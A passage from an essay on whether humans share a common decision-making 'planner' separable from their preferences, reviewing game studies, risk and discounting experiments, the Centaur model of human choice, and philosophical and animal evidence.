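To help each new player, the program used beliefs inferred from all the previous players' games. Reddy and colleagues then fitted a model to the new player's own games and checked that it matched the earlier one. The program could therefore use one model to help everyone, without fitting it to each person. This is fairly direct evidence for a shared planner, but it depends mainly on one number. The study also covered only twelve people, with an average age of 24, who all played the same game after a short practice.

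Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know the true physics but be unable to plan with it quickly enough, in which case the slower speed would not be a belief. The program can help in either case. But slow planning might also affect how the player drives, while a false belief about this game would affect only how they play it.

Reddy and colleagues inferred unknown rewards only from simulated players, who moved around a 7 × 7 grid with their direction buttons scrambled. Once the program had learned the scrambling from players with known targets, it inferred rewards accurately from the misdirected moves. A method that learned the rewards and the players' beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method that used known targets first. Reddy and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the planner from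 the reward.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess offers far more data. The website Lichess has a vast collection of games and rates each player based on their results. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) used these games to train Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from players with similar ratings. Maia is based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than people, but it does not search through future moves because searching made the predictions worse.

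Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when a network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. This matched the best result from two conventional chess engines at any level of human skill. Each network was most accurate near the rating it was trained on and gradually less accurate further away. Weak and strong players therefore plan differently but have a good deal in common, although some of the overlap must come from positions with one obvious move.

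*Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. This network predicted moves better than the Maia networks for ratings of 1100 and 1900 in almost every combination of player and opponent. That result favours a shared planner by the practical test proposed earlier. But the new network also had a different design, so sharing may not explain all of the improvement.

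*Maia-2* distinguishes between people only by their rating. This is a strength because the rating comes from results, so the observer does not have to fit it to the moves. But a reckless attacker and a patient defender with the same rating get the same predictions. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model how people think, and reports a 25% improvement from an approach that does.

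Nearly all the games have the same goal, so these networks have learned a policy for each level of skill rather than a full planner. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may make cautious moves that a network trained on ordinary games would not predict. Comparing such games with the same person's other games would show how the planner responds to a change in reward under the same rules.

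### How far ahead people look

Four-in-a-row is simple enough for beginners but has too many positions for anyone to search completely. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. According to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

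In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues modeled people's play as a search in which the player gives each position a score, explores the most promising continuations first, stops at some point, and picks a move. The procedure is the same for everyone, but the researchers fit settings such as the stopping point to each person's moves. They found that people look further ahead as they become more expert.

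*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a version of this model to represent people with hours of practice. This version expands the search 636 times, the average from the 2023 data, and so looks about five moves ahead. People who are new to a game search less deeply and score positions more simply. An observer would therefore have to update the planner's settings as a person learns, or include practice as an input.

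Planning depth also depends on the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required planning one to eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the model that best explained most people's first attempts looked exactly as far ahead as necessary. An observer who had learned the planner only from one-step puzzles would have wrongly concluded that people cannot plan further. Perhaps the constant part is a rule for deciding how far to look, but the observer would then need to know how people judge the necessary depth before they have solved the puzzle.

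Because the goal is known, researchers can also estimate how much their model leaves out. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained flexible networks on a very large set of four-in-a-row moves to estimate the best accuracy any model could achieve. If the search model is less accurate, it is missing something regular about how people play. If it does equally well, its remaining errors are probably due to randomness in people's choices.

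### Lotteries without risk

Most people would take $20 for certain over a 90% chance of $25, although the gamble is worth $22.50 on average. They may dislike risk, which would be part of the reward, or they may misjudge what the gamble is worth, which would be a bias. Because the tendency is so common, the method of invariance would assign it to the planner in either case.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate the two explanations by removing the risk and keeping almost everything else the same. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing different amounts of money. In a *lottery*, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In a *mirror*, they would be certain to receive the lottery's average payment, which is the total in all the boxes divided by 100.

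| Boxes | Lottery | Mirror | How people usually value the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with $25, 90 empty | 10% chance of $25 | $2.50 | above $2.50 |
| 90 with $25, 10 empty | 90% chance of $25 | $22.50 | below $22.50 |
| 10 with −$25, 90 empty | 10% chance of losing $25 | lose $2.50 | as worse than losing $2.50 |
| 90 with −$25, 10 empty | 90% chance of losing $25 | lose $22.50 | as better than losing $22.50 |

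The last column is the *fourfold pattern*. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, attributes it to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The theory also includes *loss aversion*, which means giving losses more weight than gains. In Oprea's experiment, people accepted a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain was about 1.5 to 2 times the possible loss.

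Oprea measured how much someone valued a set of boxes by offering a series of choices between the boxes and a guaranteed amount of money, which rose by $1 each time, and noting when the person switched. In the main experiment, 184 participants valued twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors in random order. Four other versions brought the total to 673 participants. A mirror's payment is fixed, so a taste for risk can't affect its value, and anyone who wants more money but values a mirror at any other amount is making a mistake.

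The participants made these mistakes in the same directions as in the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what we would expect to see if the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk.

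Oprea concluded that many supposed risk preferences are mistakes caused by complexity, because valuing a lottery properly takes effort and people use shortcuts instead. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so the arithmetic alone was probably not the problem. Oprea claims only that valuations like these are an unreliable way to measure risk preferences, not that people have none.

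The interpretation affects what a helper should do. Suppose Ana values the lottery with 90 full boxes at $18, and someone offers her $19 for it. If $18 reflects her dislike of risk, the helper should advise her to sell. If she is indifferent to risk and has misjudged the lottery's value, the helper should advise her to keep it, because selling would cost her $3.50 on average.

### Were the participants confused?

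Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* (2025). They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid. The remaining 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this evidence, the pattern in lotteries does depend on risk.

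Confusion could have produced the pattern in mirrors, either because some people thought the mirrors were lotteries or because others answered carelessly. Simonsohn explains the second possibility on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a mirror that pays $2.50 and undervalue one that pays $22.50. The same happens with losses, so random answers produce the whole fourfold pattern. They also produce a correlation between lotteries and mirrors, because people careless with one are probably careless with the other.

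Oprea's participants showed other signs of carelessness. About 21% contradicted themselves, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no errors on the questions, 12.4% contradicted themselves. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) reports that in another test of Oprea's method, 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and that these people made most of the mistakes about mirrors.

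In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each error before continuing, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Oprea also objected to the use of medians. Among people who made no errors, the average valuation of every mirror still differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before.

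The reply makes a good case that Banki and colleagues overestimated how many people were still confused about the rules. It is less convincing about careless answers, because a few of them can shift an average without affecting the median. Oprea also notes that about 75% of the errors were in the predicted direction, even among people who had answered every question correctly. But someone choosing values at random would err in that direction about 80% of the time on the tasks in the table and the similar ones with 25 or 75 full boxes.

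Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, replies that careless answering is one of the shortcuts that mirrors were designed to detect. Both sides therefore accept that carelessness can produce the fourfold pattern, but they disagree about how much of the evidence for prospect theory it explains. The critics' best argument is that participants in earlier experiments contradicted themselves much less often, so carelessness in Oprea's experiment may be weak evidence that they were careless too.

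A simpler test is to ask people to choose between two options. Choosing at random then moves the results towards an even split, so it can't produce the pattern. The evidence from such tests conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose nearly the same way with lotteries and mirrors, while Data Colada describes one by Wu in which they chose very differently.

The largest study so far, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics. It included several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. In the main one, people chose between a chance of winning $30 and a certain amount that was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payment. Someone indifferent to risk would take the certain amount half the time, but the participants took it 74% of the time. The riskless version replaced the gamble with an exact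 payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30.

Bernheim and colleagues also asked participants to fill in a table of each option's possible payments and their probabilities, which let them identify choices in which someone had mistaken a riskless option for a risky one. Among participants who were not confused, the preference for the certain amount remained strong with real gambles but became much weaker in the riskless tasks. They attribute the weaker preference that remained to causes that do not imply any mistake about the gambles. This was not a direct repeat of Oprea's experiment, because they studied a general preference for safer options and one other effect, not the fourfold pattern or loss aversion.

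The dispute is still open, but the mirrors now look like weak evidence that most attitudes to risk are mistakes. That doesn't show that these attitudes are values, because someone who misjudges probabilities would show a bias in lotteries but not in mirrors, which have no probabilities to misjudge.

Asking people how confident they are in a choice might help identify mistakes, but Bernheim and colleagues found that people often reported low confidence only because they worried about an unlucky result. Enke and Graeber defend their own measure in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, defining it as a person's uncertainty about which decision is best given their preferences, judged before the outcome is known.

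### When money is not the only goal

Oprea's calculation of mistakes assumes that participants wanted as much money as possible, but they may also have wanted to finish quickly. They had a 20% chance of a bonus, which depended on one randomly chosen row from one of 28 lists of choices. Suppose someone undervalued the $22.50 mirror by $5, on a list that ran from $0 to $25 in steps of $1. They would lose $12.50 over five rows, or an average of about 48 cents if that list determined the bonus. Given the 20% chance of a bonus and the 28 lists, the expected loss would be about a third of a cent.

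For someone who values their time, a quick guess may be the best choice. Oprea accepts that a mistake about payment can be optimal once the effort of avoiding it is taken into account. In one version of the experiment, students played for five times as much money, and the fourfold pattern became weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. The students were also better at mathematics, so the higher payments may not be the only reason. The wish to save effort, like other shared values, could end up in the inferred planner.

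The same problem affects games. Reddy and colleagues assumed that Lunar Lander players wanted to land safely and avoid high speeds. A player who enjoyed flying fast would take more risks and crash more often, so the program could mistake this enjoyment for a false belief about the physics.

### From games to careers

Even if a player wants only to win, the planner learned from a game may not apply elsewhere. Lunar Lander's speed and a player's chess rating have no obvious meaning in a choice of career. The general form of the planner, such as a search that stops after a certain number of steps, might carry over, but the number of steps might not. A chess player can learn from thousands of games with clear results, while most people choose a career only a few times and never find out how the alternatives would have gone. It is not even clear how much people plan in their friendships.

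The dispute about mirrors shows that transfer is difficult to establish even in a much easier case. Lotteries and mirrors use the same boxes, and the same people valued both in about half an hour, yet researchers disagree about whether the mistakes in one also occur in the other. Bernheim and colleagues list six possible reasons why people might behave alike in risky and riskless tasks, and only three imply that the risky choices are mistaken. They also warn against judging a riskless task's suitability by whether it produces the same pattern, because that assumes the conclusion.

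A better test would be to learn the planner from one task with a known goal and predict behaviour in another. For example, researchers could learn the planner from people playing several games, then predict how the same people behave in a simulated working life where they are paid to earn as much as possible. The simulation would include years of training, uncertain jobs and few chances to start again. Accurate predictions would make it more plausible that the same planner operates in real careers, but the test can't be repeated there because nobody sets the goal.

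Suppose Ana looks only a few moves ahead in every game she plays, and she leaves medical school in her second year. If she plans her career the same way, she may have given too little weight to the decades after her exams, and a helper might encourage her to return. If she looks much further ahead when choosing a career, she may have left because she doesn't want to be a doctor.

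## How constant human decision-making is across people, cultures and tasks

The method of invariance works only if people share a planner. If everyone follows the earlier formula for impatience, V = A / (1 + kt), their planners have the same form. If everyone also has the same k, their planners have the same parameters too. An observer who can rely on both has to learn the planner only once. If only the form is reliable, the observer has to estimate k for each person from the same choices used to infer what that person wants.

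### Risky choices in 19 countries

Prospect theory describes several biases that could belong to a shared planner. Kahneman and Tversky based it on questions they asked students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, with at most 141 people answering each question. In one pair of questions, most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

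The second question is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If u(x) is the reward from x pounds and u(0) = 0, the first preference means that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 u(4,000). Then 0.25 u(3,000) is more than 0.2 u(4,000), so anyone who maximises expected reward should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. No reward function for money makes both choices optimal. This pair of choices is better evidence about the planner than Ana's doughnut, because it doesn't depend on how much people value each sum.

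For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), a team led by Kai Ruggeri asked 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages 17 questions from the original 1979 study. When the team pooled the countries, 12 of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions matched the 1979 results. Ten of the 13 held in every country. The other three all tested the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses, and one of them held in only 16% of the countries.

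The size of the effects was less constant. About 77% of them were smaller than in 1979, and the countries differed on every question by more than sampling error could explain. In the pair above, 65% of the original participants preferred the 20% chance of 4,000, while the new participants split almost evenly. The contrast still appeared because most people again took the certain amount in the first question.

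The team also reports that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choices, but random answers would fit it 75% of the time, because the theory allows three of the four possible answers to each pair of questions. Stronger evidence is that 47% of the answers followed the one pattern that only prospect theory predicts, while 9% followed the opposite pattern. If people had answered at random, the two would have been equally common. Still, the most common number of these distinctive patterns in one person was five out of 13, so the theory describes populations better than individuals.

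Prospect theory's parameters also differ between places and times. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* cites estimates from 53 nations that vary substantially. The paper's own Italian participants, who answered during periods of upheaval, had an unusually strong preference for guaranteed outcomes and mostly did not show the reflection effect.

The argument that no reward explains the 1979 choices depends on people caring only about the money. Suppose Ana values each 1,000 pounds at 1, and would feel regret worth −1.5 if she gave up a certain gain and won nothing. The 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.9 to her, slightly less than the 3 she gets from a certain 3,000. In the second question neither option is certain, so this regret doesn't arise, and she takes the 20% chance of 4,000, worth 0.8, over the 25% chance of 3,000, worth 0.75. She therefore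 maximises her expected reward perfectly while making both of the majority's choices.

Regret may well be widespread. In *Parsing cultural impacts on regret and risk*, 117 people in Iran, China and the United Kingdom gambled on a wheel of fortune, and the best model of their choices included anticipated regret in all six groups. The role of regret was therefore constant in form across three quite different cultures, but an observer can't tell from this whether avoiding regret is a bias or something people want.

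### Waiting for money in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries with about 76% of the world's population. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, then between similar options with a larger or smaller delayed amount. People elsewhere chose between sums worth the same share of the average local income. Each person received a score from 0 (complete patience) to 19.

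People in every country discounted the future. Average impatience scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in individual scores, so knowing someone's country would reduce the typical error in guessing their score by only about a tenth.

The survey also tested for present bias and other inconsistencies. Every inconsistency appeared in every country, but only 54% of participants showed at least one of the four main ones. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore call discounting "globalizable" but not universal.

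Some of the apparent impatience comes from expected inflation, which is part of a person's world model. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $750 next year buys only what $500 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person would take $500 today over $550 or $600 next year. Scores were higher where inflation was high. But inflation also shrinks the real value of payments, so a patient person in such a country should want to postpone them. Instead, people in countries with hyperinflation were extremely impatient only about gains. Perhaps they dislike owing money, which would be part of the reward, or perhaps they plan differently for gains and losses. The choices were hypothetical, although Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose in much the same way when the money is real.

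Anlló, Bavard and colleagues found that culture affects choices more when people read a description of the options than when they learn about them by trying them (*Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*). Both of Ruggeri's surveys used descriptions, so they may overstate how much planners differ between cultures.

### One person, many measures of risk

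In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk-taking in the same people. The measures included questions about attitudes to risk, questions about how often people did risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind, and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. A correlation of 0.1 means one measure explains 1% of the variation in the other.

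Noise is part of the reason correlations between tasks are low. If people's scores correlate at only 0.5 when they repeat a task, two such tasks can't be expected to correlate above 0.5 even if they measure the same tendency. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025) covers 358 measures of risk preference and finds that behavioural tasks give much less stable results than questionnaires. But noise that limits repeat correlations to 0.5 would not bring a perfect correlation between tasks down to 0.1. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that whether people with better working memory or numeracy took more risks also varied between behavioural tasks. They attribute these differences to how each task presents the options.

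Frey and colleagues did find a stable general factor in people's risk taking. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, it accounted for 61% of the variance their model could explain, and seven narrower factors, including health, traffic and monetary lotteries, accounted for the rest. When 109 of the participants returned after six months, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores.

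This general factor is constant across tasks but differs between people, so it can't be part of a planner that everyone shares. It might be a personal parameter of the planner, or it might equally be a reward, since someone who drives fast, skis off-piste and changes jobs on impulse may simply enjoy excitement.

### One distortion in 31 experiments

Frey's correlations show whether the same people take the most risks in every task. People could still make the same kind of mistake in every task, even if a different person made the largest one each time. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, looked for such a mistake in 31 experiments with 8,200 participants. Participants decided, for example, how much to save at different interest rates, how much to work at different wages and how much to give away, and predicted what a share would be worth later. After each decision,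 they stated the chance that it was not their best one, which the researchers call *cognitive uncertainty*.

In 93% of the experiments, people who were more uncertain responded less when the interest rate, wage or other quantity changed. On average, the response was a third weaker at an uncertainty of 50% than at zero. Enke and colleagues call this *behavioural attenuation* and explain it with a simple model:

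average choice = λ × best choice + (1 − λ) × default choice

The default is what the person would choose before looking at the details. The weight λ is σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₐ²), where σₐ² is the noise in the person's sense of what is best and σ₀² is how much they expect the best choice to vary. Suppose Ana's best choice is to do 10 jobs when each pays $1 and 20 when each pays $2. If her default is 15 and λ is 2/3, she will do about 11.7 jobs at the lower wage and 18.3 at the higher one, an increase of about 6.7 instead of 10.

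Models of cognitive noise are probably the best candidate so far for a planner with one form across many tasks. In these models, the brain copes sensibly with its own imprecision, and well-known biases result. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews such models and adds that seemingly irrelevant features of a situation can change how severe a bias is.

However, the parameter λ does not seem to be a fixed trait. When Enke and colleagues used only the differences between people, the effect shrank by three quarters. Much of the attenuation therefore comes from the same person being surer in some rounds than in others. For example, deciding how much to work is easy when the wage is zero. An observer would need to know how difficult Ana finds each decision as well as what she is like in general.

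The theory also covers only underreaction to things that matter, not overreaction to irrelevant details such as the wording of a question. Enke's registration of the study (2024) restricts recruitment to the United States and the United Kingdom. The evidence therefore covers many tasks but few cultures, the reverse of Ruggeri's.

A different reward can also produce choices that look like attenuation. The number of jobs Ana does fits the formula 5 + 6.7w, where w is the wage in dollars. A perfect maximiser would follow the same formula if she enjoyed the first five jobs and disliked each further one a little more than the last. She would do five jobs for no pay, so testing a wage of zero might distinguish the two explanations, but a slightly more complicated reward could make them match again.

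Eight of the experiments avoid this problem because the correct answer was known, and people responded too little in those too. In the other 23, the interpretation relies on people's reports of their own uncertainty, and Bernheim and colleagues have questioned this kind of evidence.

### A model trained on 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, modelled human choices without specifying a form for the planner. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a written record of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the instructions and what has happened so far as input and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

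The table shows the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person made, converted from the paper's scores. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
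| Familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the cover story featured magic carpets instead of the spaceships in its training data. This is some evidence for regularities that hold across people and through a change of setting. The result for logical reasoning is weaker. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment also offered five, guessing evenly would have given each answer a probability of 20%.

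Two 2026 papers support a similar division between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. Centaur's extra training slightly improved its predictions in experiments it was not trained on. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. With enough adjustable parameters, a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size predicted the behaviour of new people in familiar experiments as well as Centaur did. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best language model without such training.

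### What Centaur's critics found

Some critics argue that Centaur gets its results by a shortcut. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse, but they were still better than those of the specialised models in all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. However, the text after the false order showed a person who often pressed other keys, so a careful human reader would have ignored the order too. A more worrying result is that Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments when it saw only the list of past choices.

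Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on their own models. They kept the layout of the text but replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with generic phrases. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and left them predicting worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well these models predict.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raise a more serious problem, which is that a model can predict a person's choices well without behaving like that person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 turns, and then the other does. A player switches machines once, a few turns after the change. The rule "same choice as last time" predicts every choice after the first except the switch, but a program that played by this rule would never switch. When Namazova and colleagues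 let Centaur play such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched.

They also tested a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left, and found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same game and explored to a similar degree. Matching people's earnings is easier than matching how their exploration changes with the number of turns left, because different strategies can earn the same amount.

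Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic limits of human thinking and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. It also argues that predicting behaviour would not explain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise disputes that matching people's behaviour makes Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories, but suggest using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, so that psychologists can see how much of it a theory fails to predict.

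### Why a good predictor is not yet a planner

A planner takes a reward as an input. Centaur takes a description of the task and a list of past choices, with no separate input for what the person wants. If Ben has chosen the safer lottery twenty times, Centaur will predict that he chooses it again, whether he dislikes risk or misjudges the odds. Even a perfect version would supply only a person's whole policy, which Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem already assumes is known.

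One could try to turn Centaur into a planner by changing the goal in its instructions, such as by telling it that the participant gets paid for losing points. If its predictions matched what people do under the new goal, the part of the network that stayed the same would be acting as a planner. This would be a good experiment, but it depends on the model following its instructions, which Liu and Ding dispute. Even if it succeeded, it would cover only goals that an experimenter can state and pay people to pursue.

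Centaur's training data also don't track individuals across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected such data by giving about 600 people several tasks each from a set of twelve. Their model uses a person's behavior in one task to predict that person's behavior in another. To check that the predictions depended on information about the individual, they sometimes gave the model a different person's record instead.

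The person's own record improved predictions most in tasks about risk and delay, where the probability the model typically gave to the actual response rose from about 42% to 45%. In tasks about judging and classifying things, it rose by less than half a percentage point. So people do carry something from task to task, but in these experiments it determined only a small part of their behaviour. It may also reflect their preferences rather than the planner. A person who cares about fairness will probably show it in more than one game, and the model would use that just as it would use a bias.

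In their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues told language models each participant's age, nationality, education and other details, and the models' predictions barely changed. This is weak evidence that people are alike, because the details did not help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. More likely, the models made poor use of them.

### Same form, different numbers

The evidence supports a constant form much better than constant parameters. People in very different countries discount the future and overvalue certainty. In many kinds of task, people also respond too weakly when they are unsure, though Enke and colleagues tested this only in the United States and the United Kingdom. The strength of these tendencies varies between neighbours, between tasks and sometimes from one round of an experiment to the next. Of the four kinds of sameness described earlier,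 a common formula with personal settings has the most support, though the settings also seem to change with the situation.

This weakens one of the method's main advantages. In the earlier example, comparing Ana's choices with Ben's determined their discount factor only because they shared it. If each may have their own, the comparison rules nothing out. The observer could still treat discount factors outside a certain range as unlikely. But when individuals vary as much as they did in the 61-country survey, that range will be wide, and an observer who misjudges a person's patience will also misjudge what that person wants.

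Even the constancy of form depends on what researchers assume people want. Researchers usually identify a bias by comparing behaviour with what would best serve some goal, and in most of these studies the goal is money. The dispute about Oprea's mirrors shows that this comparison can be hard even when the goal is fairly clear. It is harder still in one of the games that Enke and colleagues used, where people decide how much of a sum to share with a stranger. A researcher who assumed that the players wanted only money would count every gift as an error, and would attribute their generosity to the planner more confidently as people in more countries were found to give.

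## Whether a shared planner would make the division a fact about the mind

Even if researchers found one planner that predicted everyone's choices in every task, it would still be unclear whether people really contain a planner and a reward, or whether the pair is only a convenient way to describe what they do. If Ana's reward is a fact about her, better evidence could correct a helper who gets it wrong. If it is part of a description, somebody has to choose the description, and the helper needs to know what makes one choice better than another.

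### A fact or a stance?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong treats the division as a stance, meaning an interpretation that we adopt for some purpose, rather than a natural fact. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for predicting the outcome of a game of Go against the program AlphaZero, but physical laws are better for predicting the paths of planets. Armstrong's *preference stance* allows for irrational agents, and its purpose is to find out what people want so that somebody can satisfy those wants, rather than to predict what people will do.

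Even if this is only a stance, it feels factual. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave people the ability to model others as being like themselves. This ability produces similar judgements in almost everyone, so the judgements seem to be about the world. Similarly, "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of lightning, but describing an angry mind from scratch is far more complex than describing electromagnetism. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational, and he thinks this conclusion would not be wrong.

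A commenter objected by comparing reward functions to temperature scales. We can choose a scale on which hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, but some things are hotter than others whichever we choose. Perhaps the many reward functions that fit Ana are likewise only different ways of writing down what she really wants. The commenter thought anyone who denied that people prefer a happy life to one of pure agony would be mistaken about the world. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. This did not trouble him much, because he thought we can still define our preferences to some extent through empathy and self-reflection.

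The comparison with temperature only partly works. Even a reversed scale puts lukewarm water between hot and cold, but the rival accounts of Ana have no such ordering in common. In some she likes the apple best, and in one she wants nothing at all. Heat also flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever scale is used, and the commenter needs a similar fact about wants.

Some participants in the dispute about physics doubted that the division between planner and reward is a fact about the mind. One of them would have been astonished to find a reward in people's heads. Kokotajlo was inclined to agree with Armstrong that the division is not a natural fact, but he wasn't sure. He expected the brain to turn out to have many components. In that case, he thought, people would debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and they would call the first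 group the reward and the second the planner. On this view, the labels would depend on the outcome of the debate, so they couldn't help settle it.

### What would count as a fact

A thermostat might keep a room at 20°C because its dial is set to 20 and its sensor is accurate, or because its dial is set to 22 and its sensor reads two degrees too high. The room temperature is the same either way, but nobody would call the setting a matter of interpretation, because we can open the case and look.

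The dial and the sensor are separate parts because we can change either one without changing the other. If we turn the dial up by three degrees, the room warms by three degrees and the sensor's error stays the same. If we replace a sensor that reads two degrees too high, the room warms from 20°C to 22°C. A stove that always burns at the same rate has no such parts. We could describe it as a thermostat set to whatever temperature the room reaches, but this would be the greedy pair again, and the stove would still have no dial to turn.

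The planner would be a real component of the mind if it stayed the same while rewards varied, correctly predicted what people would do if they wanted something else, and could change without changing the reward. This is the best case for treating the division between planner and reward as a fact about people, and it applies Woodward's idea of intervention to the parts of a mind.

Finding that everyone shares a planner would support only the first of these conditions. If a factory gave every thermostat the same faulty sensor, someone who couldn't see the dials would not find the fault even by surveying a million rooms. They would have to turn a dial to a known setting or replace a sensor.

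### Changing what a rat wants

Psychologists have done something like turning the dial in animals, using a method called *outcome devaluation*. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the lever's pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. In a later test, when the lever no longer produced food, rats that had learned to dislike the lever's pellets pressed it less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

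Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because pressing produced nothing. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with the new, lower value of its pellets. In the notation used earlier, the experimenters changed r, and the rats' behaviour changed as D(w, r) predicts if D and w stay the same.

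The result depended on how much the rats had practised. Adams reported in 1982 that rats behaved as described after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this a *habit*. A rat with this habit is, for this one action, like the indifferent planner, whose output does not depend on the reward.

In 2003, Étienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross came closer to replacing the sensor by temporarily switching off a small area of the prefrontal cortex in rats that had long practised pressing a lever. The rats' pressing again depended on how much they wanted the food. This apparently changed how the rats pursued food without changing which food they wanted. Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that a rat's wants and its way of acting on them are separable, at least when it presses a lever.

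In a more dramatic example from 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge placed rats in a box with two levers that could slide out of the wall. When one lever appeared, the rats received sugar solution in their mouths, and when the other appeared, they received water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and kept away from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies short of sodium for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, without the salty water, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it much as they did the sugar lever.

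A stored response to the lever could not have produced this, because the only response the rats had learned was to avoid it. Their wants had changed suddenly, and they pursued the new want as they had the old one. However, nibbling the lever had never delivered salt. The lever only signalled that salt was coming, so the rats were attracted to a signal and not carrying out a plan.

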